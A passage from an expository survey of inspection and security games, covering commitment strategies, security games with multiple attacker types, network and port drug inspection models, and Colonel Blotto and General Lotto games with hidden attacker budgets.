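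The defender cannot do worse by moving first under this convention, because it can always announce its equilibrium strategy. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove a more general result in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, comparing the whole set of payoffs a leader can get with those it can get in equilibrium.

In a true zero-sum game, the defender gains nothing by announcing its strategy. The attacker can still play its equilibrium strategy after the announcement, and that strategy prevents the defender from doing better than the value of the game. In the container game with s = 3/4, the defender loses 0.75 items on average whether or not the attacker knows that the defender will toss a coin to decide which container to open.

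The defender's actual payoff differs from the zero-sum payoff W only by terms that depend on the attacker's choice, y. When both sides move at the same time, the defender cannot affect y and can ignore these terms, so the game can be solved as zero-sum. If the defender announces the inspection level first, the announcement affects y, so the terms matter again and results for the zero-sum game may not carry over.

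| Announced scan width | Mean use | Average of W after attackers respond, G(x) | Defender's actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.170 | −0.0756 | −0.0925 |
| 0.10 | 0.168 | −0.0738 | −0.0907 |
| 0.20 | 0.159 | −0.0724 | −0.0883 |
| 0.252 | 0.150 | −0.0722 | −0.0872 |
| 0.30 | 0.140 | −0.0724 | −0.0864 |

G is highest at a width of 0.252, but the defender's actual payoff is still rising at that point, so the commitment solution is the scanner's maximum width, 0.30. If the scanner could go wider, the solution would be about 0.375.

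### Why the attacker's cost creates the gain

When U = V, the defender's actual payoff is W − C_I × y, so announcing a width x gives it G(x) − C_I × Y(x). Widening the scan from 0.252 to 0.30 lowers G by 0.0002, but it also lowers mean use, Y, by about 0.0104, which adds 0.0010 to the payoff when C_I = 0.1. The net gain is 0.0008, about 1% of the defender's loss.

At the attacker's preferred amount of bandwidth, one more unit would earn it just enough, after the expected fine, to cover its cost, C_I. That money would come from the defender, so preventing the last unit saves the defender C_I and costs the attacker nothing. If C_I were zero, the defender would gain nothing by announcing its scan width, even though the cost of scanning would still keep the game from being zero-sum.

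For other values of U and V, each unit of use lowers the defender's payoff relative to W by

(V/U) × (F + C_I) − F.

With F = 0.25 and C_I = 0.1, this is positive as long as U is less than 1.4 times V. Attackers with a higher reward keep adding resources past the point where the extra expected fines exceed the extra damage. The defender would like these attackers to use more resources, so it announces a narrower scan than in equilibrium. For example, with U = 2, V = 1 and C_S = 0.418, the equilibrium width is 0.281 and the commitment width is 0.244.

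The defender also has to make the announcement credible. Once attackers have adapted to a scan of 0.30, mean use is 0.140, which is below R = 0.15. If the defender could then secretly cut the scan to 0.01, it would save 0.0030, almost four times what it gained from the announcement. An attacker who understood this would not believe a published target, but might be convinced by a scanner built to cover a fixed width.

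### When announcing deters the attacker altogether

Commitment helps the defender much more when attackers can stay off the band. In that version, a defender who makes no announcement scans a width of about 0.107 and gets a payoff of −0.0904. Announcing a width just above 0.201 makes intrusion unprofitable for every attacker type. The defender then collects no fines and suffers no damage, so its payoff is minus the cost of the scan, −0.0805.

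The gain of about 0.010 is more than ten times the gain in the original model, and it has the same source. Deterrence removes a mean use of 0.165, which is worth 0.0165 at C_I = 0.1, while the average of W falls by only 0.0066. The defender could not sustain this outcome without commitment, because it would have no reason to scan an empty band.

This policy barely depends on the prior over caps. At a width of 0.201, an attacker whose cap allows its preferred amount, about 0.224, just breaks even. Attackers with smaller caps do worse, so the same width deters them too. The defender needs to know only that some attackers have caps of at least 0.224 and that deterring everyone is worthwhile.

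### Attackers who may or may not be watching

A defender often does not know whether attackers can observe its policy. Korzhyk and colleagues propose a model in which the attacker sees the defender's strategy with some probability p and otherwise has to guess it. In the bandwidth game without the option to stay out, an attacker who cannot see the scan width responds to the width it expects, and one who can see it responds to the actual width. When U = V = 1, the defender's condition for an intermediate width becomes

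Y(x) − R = p × C_I × (slope of Y at x).

The slope is negative, so the defender lets mean use fall below R. The scan width is 0.252, the equilibrium value, at p = 0, rises to 0.273 at p = 0.2, and reaches the maximum of 0.30 when p is about 0.44. The defender therefore doesn't need to be sure that attackers are watching before it adopts the commitment width.

### Security games with known attackers

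The larger literature on commitment deals with choices of location. In a security game, a defender covers some targets, and an attacker chooses which to attack. Covering a target that is attacked helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but the defender's gain may not equal the attacker's loss. Police at Los Angeles International Airport used software based on such a game to place checkpoints and dog patrols. The software computed commitment strategies, on the assumption that attackers would study the patrols before acting.

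Security games need not be strategically zero-sum. Korzhyk and colleagues show this with an example in which the defender can cover only one of three targets. The attacker gets 1 for attacking an uncovered target and 0 for attacking a covered one. The defender gets 1, 2 or 3 for stopping an attack on the first, second or third target, and 0 otherwise. Even so, the defender's equilibrium strategy in any security game is the same as in the zero-sum game where the defender's payoffs are the negative of the attacker's. In the example, the defender therefore covers each target with probability 1/3, no matter how much more it values stopping an attack on the third.

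The attacker attacks the three targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, which make the defender indifferent about where to put its resource.

In this example the defender would announce the same strategy, but the announcement still raises its payoff. In equilibrium the defender gets 6/11 on average. If it announces a strategy with very slightly less coverage on the third target, the attacker goes there and the defender gets almost 1.

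Korzhyk and colleagues prove that a commitment strategy is also an equilibrium strategy if the attacker attacks only one target and any resource that can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. Airport checkpoints satisfy the second condition. Air marshals do not, because they have to fly complete tours and would respond to a hijacking on any leg. In random games with ten targets, a single attack and groups of two or three targets, the commitment strategy was not an equilibrium strategy in fewer than 6% of cases.

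### Attackers who can hit several targets

The two solutions often no longer agree when the attacker can hit two or three targets at once. That number is a kind of cap, and two of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples show how much the solution depends on whether the defender moves first. Both examples have three targets and one defender resource. The table gives the probability of covering each target.

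| Game | Order of moves | One attack | Two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive first target | Simultaneous | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Sensitive first target | Defender announces | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Sensitive second target | Simultaneous | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Sensitive second target | Defender announces | 1, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

In the first game, the defender loses 11 from an attack on the first target if it is uncovered and 10 if it is covered. An attack on either of the other two targets loses the defender 3 if the target is uncovered and nothing if it is covered. Coverage barely reduces the damage at the first target, so a defender who expects an attack there puts its resource elsewhere. An attacker with two attacks then always hits the first target, and the defender loses 12.5 on average. If the defender instead announces that it will cover the first target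 two thirds of the time, the attacker sends both attacks to the other targets, and the defender loses only 5.

These examples assume that the defender knows the number of attacks, but they also show that whether a hidden cap matters can depend on whether the attacker observes the defender's policy. In the first game, a defender who announces its strategy should use the same one against either attacker, so it needs no prior, but a defender who moves simultaneously would have to know how likely two attacks are. In the second game, covering only the first target is an equilibrium strategy under simultaneous moves whatever the prior, but the best strategy to announce depends on the number of attacks.

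Interactions between targets can have a similar effect. Wang and Shroff (2017), in *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources*, consider a zero-sum game on a network of 20 nodes, where the defender protects either nodes 1 and 2 or nodes 3 and 4. Destroying node 1 or 2 alone is worth 39 to the attacker, and destroying node 3 or 4 alone is worth 75. Against an attacker who can destroy only one node, the defender protects nodes 1 and 2 with probability 0.34. The probability would be the same against an attacker who can destroy a pair if the values of the two nodes added up. But destroying nodes 1 and 2 together splits the network and is worth 238, while destroying nodes 3 and 4 together is worth 142, so the probability rises to 0.63.

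### Several types of attacker

When the attacker's payoffs are private, the defender must choose one strategy for several types, and the link to a zero-sum game is weaker. If there is only one type, adjusting the attacker's probabilities target by target can make up for the difference between the two players' stakes, but with several types the same adjustment would also have to change the probability of each type, which the prior has already set.

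Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, gave an exact algorithm for finding the best strategy to announce to an attacker of unknown type. Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk (2016), in *Catcher-Evader Games*, proved that the problem is strongly NP-hard, even if each type attacks only one target. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time, even when the numbers in the problem are small.

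The proof turns a logic puzzle into a security game. The puzzle is whether a set of variables can be assigned true or false so that a list of conditions holds. In the game, each variable and its negation are separate targets, and the defender has enough resources to fully cover half of the targets. Against some attacker types, the defender is rewarded for full coverage. Against others, the defender suffers an unlimited loss if it spreads coverage over both targets of a variable or covers every target that could satisfy one of the conditions. The defender can reach a particular payoff only if the puzzle has a solution.

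Equilibria seem easier to compute than commitment strategies. Li and colleagues' algorithm starts with no defender resources and adds them gradually, adjusting the attackers' choices so that the strategies remain in equilibrium. It needed few steps in their experiments, but the only upper bound they could prove is exponential. Conitzer notes that this reverses the pattern in ordinary two-player games written out as tables, where commitment strategies can be found in polynomial time but equilibria are believed to be hard to compute.

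The bandwidth game shows part of the difference between finding an equilibrium and finding a commitment strategy. Li and colleagues point out that payoff terms controlled only by the opponent can be dropped in the first case but not in the second. The attacker's cost C_I introduces such a term, so the term has to be included when calculating the commitment strategy.

### Whether equilibria can be mixed and matched

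Li and colleagues also state that all equilibria of their games are interchangeable, as they are in zero-sum games. A small example shows that this is not always true. Suppose that a defender with one resource faces three equally likely types and gets 1 for covering the target under attack and 0 otherwise. Type 3 always attacks target C. The other two types choose between A and B:

- Type 1 gets 3 from A if it is uncovered and −3 if it is covered. From B it gets 1.5 or 0.5.
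- Type 2 has the same payoffs with A and B exchanged.

If the defender covers A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, type 1 expects 1.8 from A and 1.3 from B, so it attacks A, and type 2 attacks B. With probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, type 1 expects 0.6 from A and 1.1 from B, so it attacks B, and type 2 attacks A. In both cases each target faces one third of the attacks and the defender is indifferent, so both are equilibria. But combining the defender's strategy from the first with the attackers' strategies from the second does not give an equilibrium, because types 1 and 2 each get 1.3 when they could get 1.8.

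The example works only because types 1 and 2 are equally likely. If one were slightly more common, swapping their targets would change the number of attacks on A and B. In October 2026, Conitzer restricted the claim to generic games, meaning those without such coincidences, and credited the result to the AI model ChatGPT-6 Astra. The bandwidth game needs no such restriction because it is equivalent to a zero-sum game, so its equilibria are interchangeable even when there are ties.

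In Conitzer's open problem about computing these equilibria, attacker types differ only in their payoffs, and each type attacks exactly one target. The definition in Li and colleagues' paper also lets types differ in how many targets they attack, but each type must use all its attacks, so the number is an exact requirement rather than a cap.

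## Where to inspect when the attacker's load is unknown

A defender who chooses locations can sometimes ignore how much the attacker can hide. In Ruckle's game, for example, picking inspection days uniformly at random was best against any number of acts. More generally, in any zero-sum game, a defender strategy that is optimal against every cap separately is optimal under any prior over caps.

Let V(c) be the defender's expected loss in equilibrium when both players know that the attacker's cap is c, and let p(c) be the prior probability of that cap. Suppose one strategy, x*, keeps the expected loss at or below V(c) for every c. When the cap is hidden, x* then keeps the average loss at or below the sum of p(c) × V(c) over all caps. No other strategy can do better, because an attacker with cap c can still play as if the defender knew the cap, which causes an expected loss of at least V(c)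 whatever the defender does. The defender therefore doesn't need a prior, and learning the cap would not reduce its expected loss.

### Several attacks on one network

Dahan, Sela and Amin (2017), in *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks*, found a large class of games with this property. A utility moves a limited number of detectors around a pipeline network. A detector at a given node registers any attack on a particular set of pipes, and the sets for different nodes may overlap. The attacker can damage several pipes at once. The utility wants to detect as many attacks as possible, and the attacker wants as many as possible to go undetected. The game is strategically zero-sum because the two payoffs sum to zero once we subtract the total number of attacks, which the utility can't influence, from the utility's payoff.

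The result depends on two properties of the network. The cover number, n*, is the smallest number of detectors that can monitor every pipe at once. The spread number, m*, is the largest number of pipes the attacker can pick so that no detector position monitors two of them. Because each of these pipes needs its own detector, m* never exceeds n*.

With n* or more detectors, the utility can monitor everything. With fewer, it detects the same share of attacks in equilibrium for any number of attacks up to m*, and the strategy that is optimal against a single attack is also optimal for every number up to m*.

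Suppose the best inspection strategy against a single attack detects it with probability at least r wherever it falls. The same strategy detects each of k attacks with probability at least r, so on average at most k(1 − r) attacks escape. If k is at most m*, the attacker can guarantee that at least this many escape on average. It has an optimal strategy in the single-attack game that hits no pipe with probability above 1/m*, so it can multiply these probabilities by k without any exceeding 1, and then coordinate its k attacks to hit each pipe with the resulting probability.

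Beyond m*, some of the multiplied probabilities may exceed 1. The two-container game is a network game of this kind, with three slots for items in place of pipes and n* = m* = 2. A small attacker that faces a known coin toss hides its item in B half the time. Multiplying that probability by three for an attacker with three items would put an average of 1.5 items in B, which has room for only one. If the large type could hide only two items, the coin toss would be optimal against both types and the prior would not matter.

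Real networks often have large spread numbers. The table shows four of the 13 water networks on which Dahan and colleagues tested their method.

| Nodes | Spread number m* | Cover number n* | Detectors for a 75% detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 269 | 15 | 15 | 12 |
| 959 | 62 | 64 | 48 |
| 12,523 | 352 | 361 | 271 |
| 24,681 | 50 | 52 | 39 |

In the last of these networks, the utility can use the same strategy whether it expects one attack or 50. The numbers of detectors in the table come from a rotation. The utility takes n* nodes that together cover the network, arranges them in a circle, picks a starting point at random and places its b detectors on consecutive nodes. Each of these nodes then has a detector with probability b/n*, so the utility detects each attack with at least that probability, for any number of attacks, even above m*. When n* = m*, as in six of the 13 networks, the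 rotation is also an equilibrium strategy for up to m* attacks. In the other seven, its detection rate is at most 6.7% lower than the equilibrium rate.

The utility would still want to know the number of attacks for other purposes, such as planning repairs, because undetected attacks increase in proportion to the total.

### When detection can fail

The network result assumes that all targets are equally valuable, that their values are additive and that detectors never miss. In Wang and Shroff's network, the values are not additive, and the defender's policy did depend on the number of attacks.

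Bahamondes and Dahan (2023), in *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection*, drop the third assumption by giving each location its own hiding capacity and its own probability that an inspection finds what is there. They find three main equilibrium patterns, and which one applies depends on both players' resources and on the locations.

When detection is imperfect, the best search strategy can depend on the attacker's load. Suppose two warehouses have room for one item each, and the police can search one of them. A search succeeds with probability 0.9 in the first warehouse and 0.3 in the second. Against a single item, the police should search the first with probability 0.25, which gives a detection probability of 0.225 in either place. Against two items, both warehouses are full, so the police should always search the first. They then find 0.9 items on average,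 compared with 0.45 if they keep to the single-item strategy. Here m* is 2, so with perfect detection the police could have used one strategy for both loads. With imperfect detection, a smuggler with one item uses the second warehouse with probability 0.75 because searches there usually fail. Doubling that strategy for two items would put an average of 1.5 items in the second warehouse, which has room for only one.

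In *Strategic Network Inspection with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities*, Bahamondes and Dahan (2024) combine imperfect detection with overlapping monitoring sets. Even finding the defender's best response to a given attack strategy is then NP-hard, and they develop exact and approximate algorithms instead of a formula.

### Violations the inspector never sees

In von Stengel's sequential game, the inspector can ignore how many violations the attacker has committed or still plans, if penalties are proportional to rewards. The attacker sees every inspection, but the inspector never learns of a violation on a night without an inspection.

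Suppose the inspector has one inspection for three nights, and the penalty for a caught violation equals the reward for a successful one. The inspector should inspect on the first night with probability 1/4. If the inspection is still unused, the inspector should use it on the second night with probability 1/3, and otherwise on the third night. The overall probabilities of inspecting on the three nights are then 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

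The schedule is optimal against an attacker who plans one violation and against one who plans two. With a reward of 1, the inspector loses an average of 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 to an attacker who plans one violation and strikes at once, and 3/4 to one who plans two and strikes at once. If the first violation succeeds, the inspector does not know about it on the second night, but the right inspection probability is 1/3 in either case.

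Von Stengel also proves a converse. Under mild conditions, the inspector's probabilities are independent of the number of violations left only if every penalty is the same multiple of the reward at stake. For example, a thief who needs two thefts of nuclear material to build a bomb might value the first at 1 and the second at 4. With two nights and one inspection left, the inspector should inspect on the first night with probability r/(f + 2r), where r is the reward for the next theft and f is its penalty. If the penalties are also 1 and 4, this probability is 1/3 whichever theft comes next. If both penalties are 1, it is 1/3 before the first theft and 4/9 after it, so an inspector who cannot tell whether the first theft has happened needs to estimate the probability that it has.

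### Private loads, different values and limited space

McCann and Dahan study a game in which the prior matters, but the defender needs only a summary of it. The attacker places contraband items of differing value in locations with different capacities. The defender sends at most one inspection team to each location, and teams differ in their detection rate, the probability of finding each item at the location they search. The attacker's load and the defender's set of teams are private, and each side has a prior over the other's. The defender maximises the expected value of the items it detects, and the attacker minimises that value.

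In *Network Inspection Using Heterogeneous Sensors for Detecting Strategic Attacks*, McCann and Dahan had already solved a version of the game in which the sensors differ from one another, the attacks are identical and no information is private.

The attacker must place its whole load. Otherwise, an attacker trying to minimise detected value could simply place nothing. When the load is fixed, minimising the value detected is the same as maximising the value that gets through. The model therefore suits a cartel that has already decided what to ship, but it cannot show whether inspection would deter a shipment.

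We can follow the solution's three algorithms in a small example. Container A has room for three items, B for two and C for one. A light shipper has two items worth 4 each. A heavy shipper has three items worth 2 each and three worth 4 each. The two types are equally likely. The defender has two teams, with detection rates of 0.8 and 0.4.

#### Grouping locations into zones

The first step is to list each type's items from least to most valuable, with worthless dummy items to fill any spare room. The second is to put the least valuable items in the largest container and the most valuable in the smallest.

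| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light shipper | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 4 | 4 |
| Heavy shipper | 2, 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 4 |
| Average total value | 3 | 6 | 4 |

The zone algorithm compares the average value per container for A alone (3), for A and B (4.5), and for all three (4.33). A and B have the highest average, so they form the first zone. The algorithm then repeats the comparison with the remaining containers. Only C is left, so it forms a second zone with an average of 4. If two groups tie for the highest average, the algorithm takes the larger group.

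The averages fall from one zone to the next. The defender therefore wants its best teams in the first zone, while the attacker wants its cheapest items there.

#### Spreading value within a zone

B holds 6 on average and A holds 3, so a defender facing this plan would send its best team to B every time. The attacker has to bring both containers to an average of 4.5. The second algorithm does this by swapping items between a container below the target and one above it.

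In the example, the light shipper can exchange the contents of B for two dummy items in A, which moves an item worth 4 from B to A. If it does so with probability 3/4, the average in A rises by 0.5 × 0.75 × 4 = 1.5 and the average in B falls by the same amount, so both averages are now 4.5. The heavy shipper does not need to change anything.

In general, the algorithm takes one type and one of its plans at a time and moves just enough probability from that plan to a swapped version of it. McCann and Dahan prove that a suitable swap always exists until every location in the zone reaches its target. The larger location always has enough slots for the swap, and the smaller locations start with at least the target value on average.

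#### Rotating teams within a zone

The third algorithm assigns the best teams to the first zone, the next best to the second zone, and so on, and rotates them within each zone. Here the two teams go to containers A and B and swap places half the time. A and B then each have a detection probability of (0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6, and nobody inspects C.

Neither player can gain by deviating. The three containers hold average values of 4.5, 4.5 and 4, so the defender cannot do better than send its two teams to A and B. Each shipper has an item worth 4, the most valuable it owns, in the uninspected container and faces the same risk in each of the other two. The light shipper loses 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 on average and the heavy shipper 0.6 × 14 = 8.4, so the defender detects 5.4 on average.

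### The value of the game

Suppose a zone has K locations. Let D be the sum of the expected detection rates of the teams assigned to it, and E the total expected value of the items the attacker puts there. The zone contributes D × E/K to the value the defender expects to detect, and the value of the game is the sum of these contributions over all zones. In the example, the first zone contributes 1.2 × 9/2 = 5.4 and the second contributes nothing.

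McCann and Dahan's example has five locations and 16 items worth 108 in total. The first zone has three locations, teams with detection rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, and items worth 74. The second has one location, a team with a rate of 0.55, and items worth 22. The last location has no inspection. The defender detects items worth 2.5 × 74/3 + 0.55 × 22, or about 73.8. McCann and Dahan also show another placement in which, with one fixed assignment of teams, the attacker would lose 84.7.

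The prior affects the defender's policy by moving the boundaries between zones. In the three-container example, the defender ignores C when the probability of a light shipper is below 0.6. Above 0.6, the algorithm puts all three containers in one zone, because the risk of a heavy load no longer draws inspections away from a light shipper's valuables. The defender then rotates both teams through all three containers, just as it chose between the containers by coin toss in the two-container game when s was above 1/2.

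### How much of the prior the defender needs

The value formula uses the average of the lowest item value across types, then the average of the second lowest, and so on. In the example, these averages are 1, 1, 1, 2, 4 and 4. If every attacker were known to carry six items with these values, the zones, the inspection policy and the expected detection of 5.4 would be the same.

The defender needs to know only the average value of the attacker's j-th most valuable item, for each j, because the defender's payoff depends only on the expected value at each location and every attacker type prefers the same arrangement, with its least valuable items in the zone that has the best teams. If some types preferred different zones, the defender would have to know how likely each type was. When all items are worth 1, the average for the j-th most valuable item is the probability that the load contains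 at least j items.

The defender needs only the total of these averages for each location, because the algorithms set the zones without using how value is divided among items in the same container. A port authority could therefore be quite wrong about individual shipments and still choose the right policy, if its errors cancel within each location or are too small to move a boundary between zones.

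### Why hiding the detection rates brings no benefit

The zones depend on the capacities and the attacker's possible loads, but not on the inspection teams. If the two teams had rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the defender would still rotate them through A and B, and the attacker would still keep the same average value in both. The attacker's plan is therefore optimal against any teams the defender might have.

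The rule from the start of this section also applies with the players' roles reversed. An attacker strategy that is optimal against every type of defender is optimal under any prior over defenders. McCann and Dahan conclude that the defender gains nothing by concealing which teams it has or how accurate they are. It must still conceal where each team will go on a given day.

This conclusion requires the detection rate to depend only on the team. In the two-warehouse case, the rate depended on the location, so a smuggler with one item had to know both rates to choose the probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. The model also does not cover a scanner that finds cocaine more easily than fentanyl. McCann and Dahan suggest such differences as a subject for further work.

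The result also simplifies purchasing. The attacker does not adjust to the teams the defender buys, so the target values in each zone are fixed in advance. The defender can choose teams to maximise the sum of target value times detection rate, subject to its budget and the limit of one team per location. This is a version of the knapsack problem (filling a bag of limited size with the most valuable objects), which standard methods solve for realistic numbers of ports and teams.

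The algorithms are also fast enough for this purpose. With n locations in r zones, each player type needs at most n − r + 1 plans, so a defender of ten ports rotates among at most ten schedules.

### Drug shipments through American ports

McCann and Dahan apply the model to ten ports in California and eight in Florida. In each state, a drug-enforcement agency has $1 million a year to buy inspection teams, which it assigns to ports every week. A cartel ships fentanyl, heroin, cocaine, methamphetamine and cannabis in containers. They use each drug's selling price as its damage value.

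The case study combines data on container traffic, drug prices and seizures with several assumptions:

- 15% of incoming containers come from regions under cartel control, and the cartel can use 30% of those.
- Each of these containers can hide up to 10 kg of drugs.
- One team can inspect 3.8% of the containers at its port each week.
- Teams range from police trainees, who cost $150,000 and have an accuracy of 50%, to German shepherds and their handlers, who cost $400,000 and have an accuracy of 86.8%.

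The first two assumptions give a hiding capacity of 0.45 kg per incoming container. Long Beach receives 38,451 containers a week, enough to hide about 17,300 kg of drugs, and Palm Beach receives 395, enough to hide about 180 kg. Under the last two assumptions, even the best team has a detection rate of only 3.3%.

The six cartel types correspond to the years from 2017 to 2022. For each year, McCann and Dahan estimate how much of each drug entered the country by assuming that the seizures in United Nations records were 10% of the total, a rate from the US Coast Guard. They then scale the amounts down to one week and to the state's share of national container traffic. The types therefore differ in both the mix of drugs and the size of the load. The agency does not know which of the six years the coming shipments will resemble.

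To vary how much the agency knows, they generate two million priors for each state and sort them by normalised Shannon entropy. This measure of uncertainty is 0 when the agency knows the type and 1 when all six types are equally likely. For each prior, they find the best set of teams and the expected value of the drugs seized.

Reducing entropy from 1 to 0 raises the value of seized drugs by an average of $20.04 million a year in California and $7.38 million in Florida. In California, the cut from 1 to 0.9 adds almost nothing compared with the cut from 0.4 to 0.3. McCann and Dahan suggest that an agency may need some minimum knowledge of the cartel before further intelligence becomes useful.

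These figures are upper limits on what intelligence could achieve in the model, because they compare complete ignorance of which of the six types the attacker is with perfect knowledge. They measure the street value of drugs, not money the agency saves. They also depend heavily on the 10% seizure rate. If authorities seized only 5%, the estimated shipments would double.

Entropy is also an imperfect measure of what the agency would gain by learning the type. In the three-container example, the defender detects 3.2 on average from a shipper it knows to be light and 8.4 from one it knows to be heavy. When the types are equally likely, learning the type raises expected detection from 5.4 to 5.8. When the light shipper has a probability of 0.6, entropy is lower, but learning the type raises expected detection by more, from 4.8 to 5.28. At that probability, the defender is exactly at the boundary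 between two policies. Uncertainty between two years with almost the same shipments would reduce expected detection very little, however high the entropy.

The full-load rule also matters here. A cartel that learned of better intelligence might ship less, use a land border or move to another state, and the model allows none of these.

### Why the two states buy different teams

When the agency knows little, it buys many cheap, less accurate teams in Florida and fewer, more accurate ones in California. As it learns more, it shifts towards fewer, more accurate teams in Florida and a larger number of cheaper ones in California.

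McCann and Dahan attribute this to the distribution of traffic. Long Beach and Los Angeles handle 75.8% of California's containers, while the two largest ports in Florida handle only 40.9% of that state's. An agency in Florida that bought only a few expensive teams would leave large volumes of cargo unchecked. In California, an agency that knows little does best by concentrating on the two big ports. With better information, it can learn that smaller ports are likely to receive valuable drugs, which makes it worth spreading teams more widely. In Florida, better information can help the agency identify a few ports that deserve the best teams.

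At the listed prices, the agency can spend $1 million on either five terrier teams, which cost $200,000 each and are 67% accurate, or two German shepherd teams and one terrier team. If five ports have the same expected value of drugs, the five terrier teams detect about 39% more than the three-team mix, which covers only three of the ports. The mix is the better purchase if two ports hold equally large amounts and each of the other three holds less than about 30% as much as either of them. Since no port can have more than one team, the agency can increase detection at Long Beach only by buying a more accurate team.

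The model strengthens this effect by assuming that a team inspects 3.8% of the containers at its port, whatever the port's size. The same team would check about 1,460 containers a week at Long Beach and 15 at Palm Beach, at the same annual cost. If a team could instead check a fixed number of containers, its detection rate would fall as traffic rose, and the agency would have much less reason to place teams at big ports. It would also have a reason to send several teams to one port, which the model rules out. The contrast between the two states is therefore less certain than the general point that the best purchase depends on both the agency's information and the distribution of traffic.

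## Contests over several sites against an opponent with a hidden budget

An inspector who opens the right container finds the contraband however much of it there is. But a large enough raiding party will overpower the guards at a warehouse. In that case the defender has to match the attacker's force, and the attacker's cap is the total force it has available.

The Colonel Blotto game, which the mathematician Émile Borel introduced in 1921, models contests over several sites. Two players divide limited forces among the sites, each with its own value. Whoever sends more to a site wins it, and each player tries to win as much total value as possible.

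In the bandwidth game, using more of the resource raised the attacker's risk of detection, so a wider scan could persuade it to use less. In a Blotto game, extra force never hurts the player that sends it, and unused force is worth nothing. The attacker also pays no fine and has no law-abiding option. The defender therefore cannot deter an attack, only choose where and how strongly to resist it.

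### Budgets that hold only on average

In the Colonel Blotto game, a player's forces must fit its budget every time it plays. In the General Lotto game, they only have to fit the budget on average, so a security company with a budget of ten guards a night could send twenty on some nights and none on others. Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2019) describe both rules in *Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games* and explain that the Lotto rule makes games with more than two sites much easier to solve.

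A contest over several sites can be studied as a contest over one site worth the whole prize. This works because each player can plan for every site separately, as long as the average amounts it sends add up to its budget. The amounts sent to a site are proportional to its value, so a site worth a tenth of the total gets a tenth of each player's force on average.

Let A be the attacker's budget and B the defender's, and suppose both are known. The attacker's expected share of the total value is

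- A/(2B) if A is less than B;
- 1 − B/(2A) if A is at least B.

The stronger player sends an amount to the site drawn uniformly between zero and twice its budget. The weaker player sends nothing some of the time and otherwise draws from the same range. For example, an attacker with a budget of 0.8 facing a defender with a budget of 1 sends resources 80% of the time. It wins half of the contests it enters, so its overall share is 0.4.

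Extra force has diminishing returns once a player is ahead. Against a defender with a budget of 1, the attacker's first unit of budget raises its share to 0.5. The second unit adds 0.25, and the third and fourth together add only 0.125.

### One attacker, two possible budgets

In *Incomplete and Asymmetric Information in General Lotto Games*, Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues study a game in which the attacker's budget is high with probability p and low otherwise. The attacker knows its budget, but the defender knows only p and the two possible amounts. The players' shares always add up to 1, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game and every equilibrium gives the same payoffs.

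The solution has five regions. The table gives an example of each, with a defender budget of 1 and p = 1/2. When the defender draws from a range, it draws uniformly. The last column shows the attacker's share in the mean-cap benchmark.

| Region | High and low budgets | Force the defender sends | Attacker's share | Share with the average budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1.2 and 0.4 | 0 to 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
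| R2 | 3 and 1.8 | nothing (58%), or 0 to 4.8 (42%) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| R3 | 3.7 and 1.1 | nothing (9%), or 0 to 2.2 (91%) | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| R4 | 4 and 0.8 | 0 to 2 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| R5 | 4.6 and 0.2 | 0 to 1.56 (94%), or 1.56 to 7.64 (6%) | 0.55 | 0.79 |

#### Where only the average budget matters

In R1 and R2, the defender acts as if the attacker's budget were always equal to its average. That average is below the defender's budget in R1 and above it in R2.

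The second row of the table shows why this works. An attacker known to have 2.4 would send an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 4.8. Two types with an average budget of 2.4 can produce the same overall distribution if the strong one always sends more than 2.4 and the weak one always sends less. The strong type then needs a budget of 3.6 and the weak type 1.2. Budgets closer together, such as 3 and 1.8, can also produce it. The defender faces the same mixture of forces as before, so it has no reason to change its strategy.

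The attacker has no reason to change its strategy either. Each extra unit of force, up to 4.8, raises its chance of winning against the defender's strategy by the same amount, so its average share depends only on its average budget.

If the average is above the defender's budget, the pattern holds only while the high budget is at most (2 − p)/(1 − p) times the low one. This limit is 3 when p = 1/2 and never below 2. It agrees with a result in an earlier, longer version of the paper, *A General Lotto game with asymmetric budget uncertainty* (2021), that the attacker does no worse than it would with its average budget if the high budget is at most twice the low one.

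If the attacker's high budget is no larger than the defender's budget, only the attacker's average budget matters, however small the low budget is. The defender does not need to know this average to choose its strategy, because it uses the same strategy against every known budget up to its own.

#### Where the defender gives up on the strong attacker

In R3 and R4, the defender plays exactly as it would against an attacker known to be weak. The strong attacker always sends more than the defender ever does, so it wins every site.

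This happens only if the high budget is at least 2 + p/(1 − p) times the defender's, where p is the probability that the attacker is strong. The strong attacker needs at least three times the defender's budget when p is 1/2, and six times when p is 0.8. The threshold rises with p because the defender is less willing to give up against an opponent it is more likely to meet.

R3 and R4 differ only in whether the weak attacker has a larger budget than the defender. It does in R3, where the defender sometimes leaves the site empty so that it can send more at other times. In R4, the weak attacker has the smaller budget and the defender always sends something.

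#### Where the defender contests both

R5 covers games where the high budget exceeds the defender's and the low budget is small compared with the high one, plus a few special cases, such as when the weak attacker has no budget and the strong one has less than the defender. The weak attacker in the table's last row stays away about three quarters of the time, so a small force is usually enough against it. The defender therefore saves some force for an occasional large deployment that can beat the strong attacker. The defender sends more than 1.56 about 6% of the time, and the strong attacker wins 97% of its contests instead of all of them.

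Paarporn and colleagues find these strategies by treating each site as an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid whether or not it wins. They represent each player's budget limit as a penalty for each unit of force, set so that the player chooses to use exactly its budget. This method produces solutions only in R5, so they construct the equilibria in the other regions directly.

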